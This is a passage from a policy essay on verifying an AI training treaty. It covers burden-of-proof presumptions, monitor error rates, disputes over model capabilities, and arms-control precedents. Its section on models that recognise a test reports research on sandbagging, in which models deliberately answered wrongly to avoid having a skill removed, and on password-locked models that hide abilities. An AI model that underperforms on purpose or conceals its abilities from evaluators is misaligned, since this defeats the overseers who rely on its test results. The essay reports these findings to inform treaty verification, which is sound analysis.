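- the rebuttal, meaning what the accused must show and how convincingly
- the time the accused has to show it

A presumption is rebuttable if the accused may disprove the presumed fact, and conclusive if it may not. English courts presume that a person who has not been heard from for seven years is dead, but evidence that the person is alive can rebut this. English law also conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, however mature the child is shown to be. A conclusive presumption changes what the law forbids. If a treaty conclusively presumed that all of a developer's runs within 60 days were linked, it would in effect limit each developer to a total of 10^24 FLOP in any 60 days.

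Rebuttable presumptions also differ in strength. In American federal civil courts, a presumption normally requires the accused only to produce some evidence, and the accuser must still persuade the court. A stronger presumption requires the accused to persuade the court. If the judges have heard all the evidence and think it equally likely that A, the accused, trained one model or four, then B, the accuser, loses under the weaker presumption, while A loses under the stronger one.

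### What the MIRI draft assumes

Under Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if the technical body has not explicitly authorised it and it violates the limits in Article IV.

The presumption covers only the aim. It would not help B prove the size of A's runs or the links between them, which are what the two states disagree about. The clause takes effect only after B has proved a violation.

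The clause also leaves unclear which limits count. Article IV bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. If "limits" includes the lower figure, a hospital that trained a small model with 2×10^22 FLOP and forgot to request approval would legally count as trying to build superintelligence. The clause makes more sense if "limits" covers only the banned sizes.

Neither the clause nor the articles on disputes and Protective Actions give A a way to disprove the aim. The clause's wording, "shall be assumed", has no exception and looks conclusive. For chip sales between members, Scher and colleagues use the weaker phrase "presumption of approval", which leaves room to refuse a particular sale. Article XI gives an accused state five days to clarify its conduct, and A could use them to contest the triggers, for example by producing an authorisation or showing that the run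 was smaller than B thought. This answers the objection A could make that the five days would be pointless if the assumption were conclusive.

The aim matters because two other articles depend on it. Article I forbids states from seeking to develop superintelligence, so an oversized run would breach that article as well as Article IV. Article XII lets a state take Protective Actions on credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence. Under Article II(2)(a), credible evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit would be enough, without evidence of what the developer wanted.

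Suppose A had openly trained a weather model with 1.6×10^24 FLOP and no exemption. A could not defend itself by proving that it only wanted better forecasts. It could still argue that force was unnecessary, because Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate" and should normally follow milder measures such as sanctions. A state that takes such an action must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action, but the review could come after the weather centre had been destroyed.

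Scher and colleagues ignore innocent aims because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence by accident. That is a serious reason to treat all oversized runs as dangerous, but it doesn't require assuming that a weather service wants superintelligence. A clause about danger instead of aim would leave the judges freer to consider what the model was.

The assumption is weakest against states outside the agreement. Article XII allows Protective Actions against them too, but under general treaty law an agreement cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. A court hearing a complaint from such a state would have no reason to treat its aim as settled.

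### The compute presumption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a rebuttable presumption that is already in force. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. *Article 52* lets the developer contest this. Together with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it sets out the following procedure:

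1. The developer estimates the total compute before the main training run. Once it knows that the model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model is an exception.
3. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision, and the developer can reply and see its file.
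4. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision.

The European Commission places the burden on the developer and asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Useful evidence includes the model's design, its data, and its test scores, or forecasts of those scores if the model is unfinished. The further a model is above the threshold, the harder the presumption is to rebut. Safeguards don't count as a rebuttal, because the model still has the dangerous ability they restrict. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so the developer gains nothing by delaying.

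A's scientific models would probably never reach this stage. Under the guidelines, a model that can only forecast the weather falls outside the rules for general-purpose models, however much computation its training used. A narrow range of abilities is enough to exclude a model, whatever its developer's purpose.

No developer is publicly known to have contested the presumption by early December 2026. A challenge could have gone unnoticed, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has received. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict their market access since 2 August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The first test of enforcement concerned incidents at laboratories, not a disputed classification, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement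 test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

A demanding standard is acceptable in the EU because a mistake only means that a developer has to do some testing, reporting and security work. The same standard would be much harsher in a treaty that punished states. The presumption is also becoming less reliable as the link between compute and capability weakens. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, which is a more modest use than proving what any of them can do.

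### Export subsidies at the World Trade Organization

Governments have litigated over a presumption of this kind in trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised to limit their subsidised exports of farm products. Under Article 10.3 of the Agreement on Agriculture, a country that exports more than its committed quantity must establish that the excess received no export subsidy.

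The rule was tested in a dispute over Canada's exports of cheese and other dairy products. Canadian farmers sold milk for export at a lower price than milk for Canadian consumers, and the United States and New Zealand called the scheme a subsidy. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body could not decide the case because it lacked facts about the cost of producing milk. When the case returned the next year, the Appellate Body divided the burden of proof. The complaining countries had to prove that Canada had exported more than it promised, which Canada did not dispute. Canada then had to prove that the excess was unsubsidised, and any doubt would count against it. Canada argued that the cost of production should exclude some items, such as the farmers' own unpaid work. The Appellate Body disagreed and ruled against Canada.

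The European Communities lost a similar case over sugar in 2005. They had exported about 4.1 million tonnes in one year, against a limit of about 1.3 million on subsidized exports, and could not show that the rest was unsubsidized. High guaranteed prices at home had helped producers sell the extra sugar abroad for less than it cost to produce.

In these cases the trigger was a quantity in the exporter's own statistics, much like the FLOP totals in A's declaration. The exporter also knew its own farm policies better than its accusers did. But it had to prove that it had granted no export subsidy of any kind, and neither exporter succeeded. That may be because both did subsidise their exports, but it may also be that proving the trigger nearly decides the case when the presumed fact is broad enough.

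### Counting missiles and reporting doubt

American and Soviet negotiators used a conclusive presumption in SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed each country 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but not count the warheads on the missile inside. Each country could observe the other's flight tests, so the negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type would count towards the limit. All launchers for the Soviet SS-19 counted, even though one version of the missile had a single warhead.

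The treaty never entered into force, though both countries said for several years that they would respect its limits. Its counting rule overstated some forces, but each country knew in advance how the other would count, and nobody had to open a missile to apply the rule.

A training treaty could count chips in the same way, by presuming conclusively that they always run at top speed. Each of A's runs would then come to:

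1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 12 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.04×10^24 FLOP

All of A's runs would be illegal, and the dispute over links would disappear. That would be unfair to A if the rule were adopted after the runs. If A had known the rule, it could have used 900 chips at each site and stayed just below the limit. The rule would still leave unused much of the computation that the treaty meant to allow.

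Nuclear safeguards include a less drastic response to missing evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, its Board may report that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but does not have to find that the state built a weapon or even that material is missing.

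The Board used this power against North Korea in April 1993. Samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and it had refused to let inspectors visit two sites. The Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion, and it reported the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board made both findings about Iran in June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel was not acting on the Board's behalf, but its attack suggests that a finding of doubt does not protect an accused state from being attacked.

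Article VII of the MIRI draft contains a related rule. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some AI hardware, the owner must switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off, even if nobody has proved a breach. Such a rule would suit a state that had honestly lost its records, because the state would temporarily lose the use of its chips but would not be found in breach. The consequences must still be severe enough that a cheating state doesn't prefer to destroy its records and accept a finding of doubt.

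### How much an alarm proves

Drafters might also want a trigger that does not rely on the accused state's declaration, such as a flag from a monitor attached to its chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags 90% of breaches and 5% of lawful runs. A flag is stronger evidence when breaches are more common. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs.

| | If 2% of runs are breaches | If 20% of runs are breaches |
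|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 20 | 200 |
| Breaches that the monitor flags | 18 | 180 |
| Lawful runs that the monitor flags | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged run is a breach | 18 ÷ 67 ≈ 27% | 180 ÷ 220 ≈ 82% |

The monitor has the same error rates in both columns. When breaches are rare, there are so many lawful runs that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct flags. A flag alone would meet the civil standard of proof only if more than about 5% of all runs were breaches.

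Nobody would know the true share. If the treaty deterred cheating, the share would fall, and each flag would become weaker evidence. A and B would also disagree about the share, because B already suspects A.

Drafters could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging a run. If it then caught 70% of breaches and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of lawful runs, a flagged run would have a 74% chance of being a breach, even if only 2% of all runs were breaches. But the monitor would miss six of the 20 breaches instead of two. Drafters could also require flags from two monitors, each as accurate as the original. If the monitors' errors were independent, a run flagged by both would have an 87% chance of being a breach, and the pair would miss about four breaches.

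The right trigger for a presumption depends on what the presumption leads to. A 27% chance of a breach is a good reason to inspect a site, but not to seize its chips. Someone who thinks that clearing a real breach is nine times as harmful as condemning a lawful run should condemn whenever the probability of a breach is above 10%. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would choose a far higher ratio than nine. But the harm of condemning a lawful run also grows with the penalty, and would be enormous if the penalty were an attack on a nuclear power.

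A chance to rebut can make a weak trigger useful. If 90% of the innocent states in the first column of the table clear themselves, and 10% of the guilty ones do so with false evidence, about 16 breaches and five lawful runs remain, so the chance that a remaining case is a breach is 77%. If only half of the innocent states can clear themselves, about 16 breaches and 24 or 25 lawful runs remain, and the chance is 40%. A weak trigger is therefore fair only if innocent states can usually prove their innocence, which depends on the records they had to keep and the time they have to answer.

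### A clause for the example case

For the four runs, an invented clause might work like this:

- **Trigger:** Organisations under common control carried out several runs within 90 days, and the runs together exceed 10^24 FLOP. There is also at least one sign of a link, such as a transfer between sites large enough to contain a model's weights.
- **Presumed fact:** The runs shared weights and count as one.
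- **Rebuttal:** The state shows that, more likely than not, no group of runs with shared weights exceeds 10^24 FLOP.
- **Time:** The state has 30 days, or longer if the technical body needs more time to repeat parts of the runs.

B could prove the combined size from A's own declaration, but it would still need some sign that the runs were linked. B's electricity data wouldn't be enough, but the whistleblower's account might be if it led inspectors to a record of a transfer. If no sign of a link were required, any national laboratory that trained four unrelated models in one season would have to defend itself.

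Once the presumption applied, A would not have to disprove every possible link. Suppose the runs were consecutive and each could have continued at most one earlier run. A would win by proving that any two of the last three runs began with random weights, because no chain could then contain more than two runs, or 8×10^23 FLOP. Proving this for only one would leave a possible chain of three. If the runs were simultaneous, A could show that checkpoints saved on the same day at different sites had unrelated weights.

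The best evidence would be the opening checkpoints and the seeds that generated them. If A had deleted those files, comparing the finished models might still clear A, provided they had the same design. If the designs differed, A could argue from the difference that one run could not simply have continued another.

If a disk failure had destroyed the opening checkpoints of the third and fourth runs, the clause would reverse the result, and A would lose unless the finished models or other evidence ruled out a chain of three.

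The MIRI draft's five days would be too short for this. Repeating a sample of the training would take days, and A and B would first have to agree on experts, a secure place to work and an acceptable level of mismatch. But a guilty state could use a longer period to fabricate records. That risk is smaller if A lodged hashes of its files during training.

### Objections to shifting the burden

A can often rebut an accusation of shared weights by proving that its run began with random weights, and therefore not with another run's weights. This answers critics who object that A would have to prove a negative, namely that no weights ever moved between its sites. The same answer does not work for distillation, because A might have to account for the origin of a trillion tokens to show that none of its training data came from its other models. The invented clause therefore covers only shared weights,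 and B would have to prove distillation in the ordinary way.

A rebuttal may also expose secrets. A state that trained models for its navy might accept a ruling against it rather than show anyone the weights, and a rival could bring complaints just to force that choice. Sealed inspections reduce this risk, as does choosing evidence that reveals little. For example, an initial checkpoint of random weights reveals a model's size and layout but nothing it has learned. The training data for the first few steps would reveal more, so only the agreed experts should see it. A treaty can also limit complaints, as the MIRI draft does by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

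False alarms would be hardest on states that do a lot of lawful training. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a country with 400 lawful runs a year would face about 20 false accusations, compared with one for a country with 20 runs. Drafters could let a first flag lead only to a request for records, and presume a breach only after a second, independent sign. This would slow the response to a real breach, which is a serious drawback if the run is still going on.

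Finally, a rival could set off the presumption itself. B's intelligence service might hack a monitor so that it reported forbidden training, or send a large file of meaningless data between A's sites to imitate a transfer of weights. It could also destroy A's checkpoints just before complaining. Storing copies of the checkpoints with a neutral custodian would protect A against their destruction, and a trigger that required evidence from two separately controlled systems would be harder to fake. The treaty could also lift the presumption if A proved that someone had tampered with its evidence. A guilty A would then have a reason to stage a break-in, so judges should give much more weight to an intrusion that A reported when it happened than to one it discovered after B's complaint.

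## When experts disagree about what a model can do

Under a capability limit, or a presumption that A may rebut with test scores, the judges would have to decide what A's model can do. Compute limits avoid that question, which is one reason drafters prefer them. If the question arose, A and B would each send an expert who had tested the model, and the two could report opposite results even if both were competent and honest.

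### The software around the model

Experts can differ in their elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training they use to get the best performance from a model. ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much elicitation matters. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares how many actions it takes with how many a typical person took. Testers connect a model to the games through a harness, software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves.

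ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026 on its leaderboard, *Results*. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Astra needed a special setup to reach that score. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a single setup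 without developer-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. It explains that the standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. In a treaty dispute over dangerous abilities, the adapted score would be the better guide, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model would use the best software available.

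Testers also choose how long a model may reason before each move. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at the low one. With extended reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at the low setting. An expert who ran a few tests with little or no reasoning therefore could not safely estimate how the model would score with much more.

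### Best performance and reliable performance

Experts who use the same software can still disagree about what counts as a pass. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Each succeeded at least once in every group, for a score of 100%. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8%.

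Most of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is:

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

Weaker models' scores fell far more when they had to succeed every time rather than at least once. Across all 18 models, the drop ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The right pass mark for a model depends on the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. If an attacker can try again after each failure, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. If the first failure would alert the victim, the 10% success rate on a single attempt matters more. If a treaty bans models "able" to carry out cyberattacks without specifying a measure, the experts have to choose one, and each will probably choose the one that suits the state that hired them.

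### Models that recognise a test

A low score may also mean that the model performed below its ability. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation examines how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability test is meant to measure the most it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts for an earlier Anthropic model. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

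Researchers have seen models underperform on tests on purpose, which they call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, some models gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily do worse, but if A's model failed a test, B could argue that the model had sandbagged, and A would find it hard to prove otherwise.

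A state could also hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A small amount of further training on good answers often restored the hidden ability without the password. Experts allowed to retrain A's model would therefore have a much better chance of finding a hidden ability than experts allowed only to give it tasks. However, the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, and a government might find a method that is harder to undo.

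The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control of AI should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual release and monitoring in use. Records of real use would also help a tribunal. If they showed that A's model had broken into a network for a paying customer, the judges would not need to know how it behaves in a test. But if A had never released the model, there would be no such records.

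### American evaluations of Chinese models

Governments already test models from rival countries. The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It estimates how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes one such result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two different lags for one Chinese model, released in June 2026. Overall it matched an American model released six months earlier, but in cybersecurity it matched one released only four months earlier.

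In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, in stages from causing a crash to running any code it likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage. The best models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
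- The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

Experts for two states could draw opposite conclusions from these results. One could say that Kimi K3 usually gets stuck about halfway through the network and cannot finish an attack on Chrome's software, while the other could point out that it has taken over a whole company network without help. Ten attempts are also too few to settle how often it succeeds. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, a second team that made ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes.

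The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the latest American models in cybersecurity. A week earlier, it had tied one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, for text on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Both findings can be true, because people can like two models' answers equally even if one model is worse at hacking.

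UK AISI and CAISI disclosed the main weaknesses of their method. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber abilities rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which could have made the comparison unfair, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals do not explain the gap. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, so Moonshot could repeat that part of the test.

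CAISI is harder to defend as a neutral judge. When it published a study of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement on the NIST website that "American AI dominates". In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no permanent leader and had recently stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He wrote that its previous leader had lost the job after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards that leader's former employer. None of this shows that the scores for Kimi K3 are wrong, but CAISI answers to a government with an interest in the result, and what it publishes can change.

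That interest could also reverse. The American government gains from a Chinese model's low score in a contest over prestige, but it would gain from a high score if it accused China of training a forbidden model. British participation would not reassure China much, since Britain is an American ally.

### The date at which ability counts

Some disagreements about ability arise because the experts are answering different questions. A treaty could ask any of these four:

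| Question | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do in tests? | Test records | A state that tests carelessly gets low scores |
| What could it do with more effort? | New tests with the best methods available | The answer changes whenever methods improve |
| What could it do when training ended? | New tests with the methods of that date | Testers have to reconstruct old software |
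| What could its makers foresee? | Forecasts, results from earlier models, internal messages | A state can avoid writing its expectations down |

Two evaluations of the same weights can produce very different scores. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and ARC Prize lists its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, later reported a score of 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. ARC Prize keeps some games secret, so the two scores may cover different games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

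Suppose a treaty had banned any model that scored above 50%. This is only an illustration, because the test measures puzzle-solving rather than danger. Opus 5 would have been lawful in July by its test record. If the treaty covered what the model could do with more effort, the Strands result would make it unlawful, although nobody had changed its weights. A developer that had tested its model in good faith could then be in breach because of software another company wrote months later.

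If the treaty's test were what Opus 5 could do when training ended, the judges would have to decide whether the harness was really new. Developers already knew how to keep a model's reasoning and summarise its past moves, and OpenAI used both methods in its own products. OpenAI's article on ARC-AGI-3 appeared five days after Opus 5. A state that trained a similar model in August could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a large improvement from a better harness. That claim would be more plausible from a state that finished training in June.

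Drafters could add a safety margin, but it would have to be very large. Opus 5's reported score more than tripled. To allow for such a rise, a treaty meant to keep models below 50% would have to forbid any model that scored above about 15% at the end of training.

A better solution is to separate a breach of the training rule from the duty to act on later discoveries. The treaty could have the tribunal judge a training run by the methods known when training ended, using the developer's forecasts as evidence of whether it took reasonable care. If later methods revealed a prohibited ability, the state would have to report it and restrict the model, but would not have broken the training rule. To stop states from delaying their tests, the treaty should also require a standard test at the end of every large run.

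### Questioning and choosing experts

Courts and arbitrators sometimes question both sides' experts together, a method that Australian courts made popular. The experts first meet and list what they agree on, and then the judges put the same questions to each of them. In a dispute like the one over ARC-AGI-3, the experts would quickly agree on both scores and on why they differ. The judges would only have to decide the legal question of which setup the treaty meant.

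Joint questioning requires experts who testify as witnesses. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina and Uruguay presented scientists as members of their legal teams, so the other side could not question them that way. The International Court of Justice said it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses. Joint questioning also helps less when the experts disagree about the result of a test that nobody has run, such as whether another month of work would bring out a model's hidden ability.

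The judges can appoint their own experts instead. Two judges dissented in *Pulp Mills* partly because the Court had not done so. But it is difficult to find experts whom both states will trust. In a dispute over hormones in beef, a World Trade Organization panel consulted two scientists who had taken part in the international safety assessments that the Europeans were contesting. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2008 that this had denied the Europeans a fair process. For the same reason, CAISI staff who had already tested A's model should not advise the tribunal on it. Former employees of a competing laboratory would raise similar doubts, and few other people have the necessary skills.

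Neutral experts would still need a test that both states accepted. The states could agree on tasks and pass marks most easily before either knew the results, because neither could yet tell which choices would help it. They would also need neutral hardware. If A ran the test in its own data centre, it could limit the model's reasoning or change the harness, and if B ran it, A would have to hand over the weights.

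### A joint test for the example case

Suppose the treaty also forbids any model that can break into a company's network without human help in at least half of its attempts. B says that one of A's four models can do this. A replies that the model only helps scientists write code. A joint test could work as follows:

1. A neutral data centre loads the copy of the weights that A lodged when training ended and checks its hash. The computers have no outside connection.
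2. Before anyone runs the model, the tribunal sets the test at 100 attempts, ten on each of ten simulated networks. It sets the pass mark at 40 completed attacks.
3. A and B each design networks and submit them under seal. Neutral experts choose five from each side and try them on a public model of known ability, which should reveal a network that is faulty or absurdly easy.
4. A supplies the harness and instructions that its own staff use. Teams from both states then get four weeks and equal computing power to improve the model's results on practice networks. They may use a limited amount of further training.
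5. Neutral experts run the final test twice, using the better of the two teams' setups each time. The first time, they allow only methods that were public or known to A when training ended. The second time, they allow everything.
6. The experts for A and B examine the records and answer the judges' questions together.

The pass mark is below 50 because chance affects the result. Assuming every attempt is independent, the table shows how often the test would misjudge a lawful model with a true success rate of 30% and a forbidden model with a true success rate of 50%.

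| Attempts | Pass mark | Lawful model reaches the pass mark | Forbidden model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 2% | 2% |

The larger test is affordable. If each attempt used 100 million tokens, the limit in the test of Kimi K3, 100 attempts would take 10 billion. At two operations per parameter and token, a model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly:

2 × 70×10^9 parameters × 10^10 tokens = 1.4×10^21 FLOP

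That is about 0.35% of the compute of one of A's training runs, though long texts would add to it.

The real error rates would be higher than those in the table. Attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 attempts on ten networks provide less information than 100 attempts on 100 different networks. The test networks may also be easier or harder to break into than those of real companies, which have staff watching for intruders.

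The four weeks of preparation are meant to deal with sandbagging and weak elicitation. A's team knows the model best but has no reason to improve its score. B's team does have a reason, but it is new to the model and might still miss a well-hidden ability. It might also overestimate the model, because further training can teach a model something it could not do before. To check for this, the neutral experts could give the same training to a public model known to be weak at hacking. If that model improved as much as A's did, the training had probably added the ability and not just revealed it.

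The run with old methods is the least certain part, because the people building the harness know which later ideas worked. Even if they use only 2026 methods, their harness may be better than any that existed in 2026. A could reduce the problem by depositing its own harness and test results with the weights at the end of training, but it might deposit a poor harness.

Finally, no pass mark is reliable for a model whose true success rate is close to it. A model that truly succeeds 40% of the time is lawful under this treaty, but it would reach the pass mark in about half of tests, and a second test could easily give the opposite result from the first.

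## Two arms control disputes: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The United States has twice accused Moscow of breaking an arms control treaty in a way that resembles B's complaint against A. In the 1980s it objected to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which had a lawful declared purpose but a design that suited an unlawful one. From 2013 it objected to the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia had tested in two steps, each of which looked lawful alone. Each dispute lasted about six years, and no court ruled on either. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the first breach. Russia denied the second until the treaty ended, but evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the accusation.

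### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country deterred an attack by being able to strike back, and a nationwide defence in one might have taken that ability away from the other. Such a defence needs large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty restricted radars as well as interceptor missiles. Article VI allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A radar on the periphery can warn of an attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

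In Agreed Statement F (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972), the two governments added a numerical limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. A radar needed an exemption if its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. Radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" were exempt and could be built anywhere.

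An American satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. Cloud and the long northern nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites.

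Nobody could seriously have argued that the radar was below the numerical limit. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives the transmitting antenna of this type of radar as 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres. The average power that would bring it to the limit is:

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 watts

The Krasnoyarsk case depended on the exemption, just as B's case depends on the links between A's runs. Under the usual rule on the burden of proof, the Soviet Union would have had to show that the exemption applied.

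### What the design revealed

The American analysts compared the radar with others whose purpose they already knew:

| Feature | What the analysts found | If the purpose was early warning | If the purpose was satellite tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | About 760 km from the nearest border | Illegal | Legal |
| Direction | North-east, across eastern Siberia | Fills a gap in the warning network | No obvious reason for it |
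| Tilt of the antennas | 20° | Matches known early-warning radars | Known tracking radars combined 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° |
| Size of the receiver | 95 metres long and apparently 86 metres high when complete | Matches other new early-warning radars | Known tracking radars had a different shape |

The tilt matters because a missile first appears near the horizon. The older Soviet early-warning radars, with the same 20° tilt, could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65° above it. Satellites cross the whole sky, so the radars that tracked them used antennas at several angles.

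The direction the radar faced was the best evidence of its purpose, because engineers had to choose it for this radar in particular, and they chose the one that closed the gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The tilt and size also suggested early warning, but they were not independent signs, since the Soviet Union would have copied both if it had reused an existing design to save money. The site made an early-warning radar illegal, but it was not evidence of purpose, because a tracking radar could lawfully have been built there.

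The Soviet claim was also partly true. Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space. Agreed Statement F did not specify whether a radar with a second purpose would still be exempt. The EU's AI Act closes this gap with the words "sole purpose". Podvig nevertheless concludes that the radar should have counted as an early-warning radar, because it was the same type as two other early-warning radars. A tribunal would have had good reason to agree, because large early-warning radars can generally track satellites too. If any real tracking work were enough for an exemption, Article VI would have restricted almost none of them.

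### The 1987 visit

The American government said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar in the wrong place, and that it might be part of a forbidden nationwide defence. It became more certain of the first accusation over time. In a January 1984 report to Congress, it called the radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984), and in a letter the following year it dropped the qualification (Reagan Library, 1985).

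American officials disagreed about the second accusation. The Pentagon stressed that such radars could form the basis of a nationwide defence, while CIA officials described a use in early warning, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). In a secret report of June 1986, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had built the radar to close the last gap in its warning network, and had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The government declassified that report only in 2000, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). A tribunal that relied on Washington's public statements would have missed the most accurate American account of the radar.

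In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress, four of their staff and two scientists visit the site for four hours. They took about 1,000 photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported their conclusion that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". They found a shoddy building, at least two years from completion, whose walls were not reinforced against a nuclear blast. They thought it would probably never be usable for missile defence. The State Department replied that nothing they had seen changed its view.

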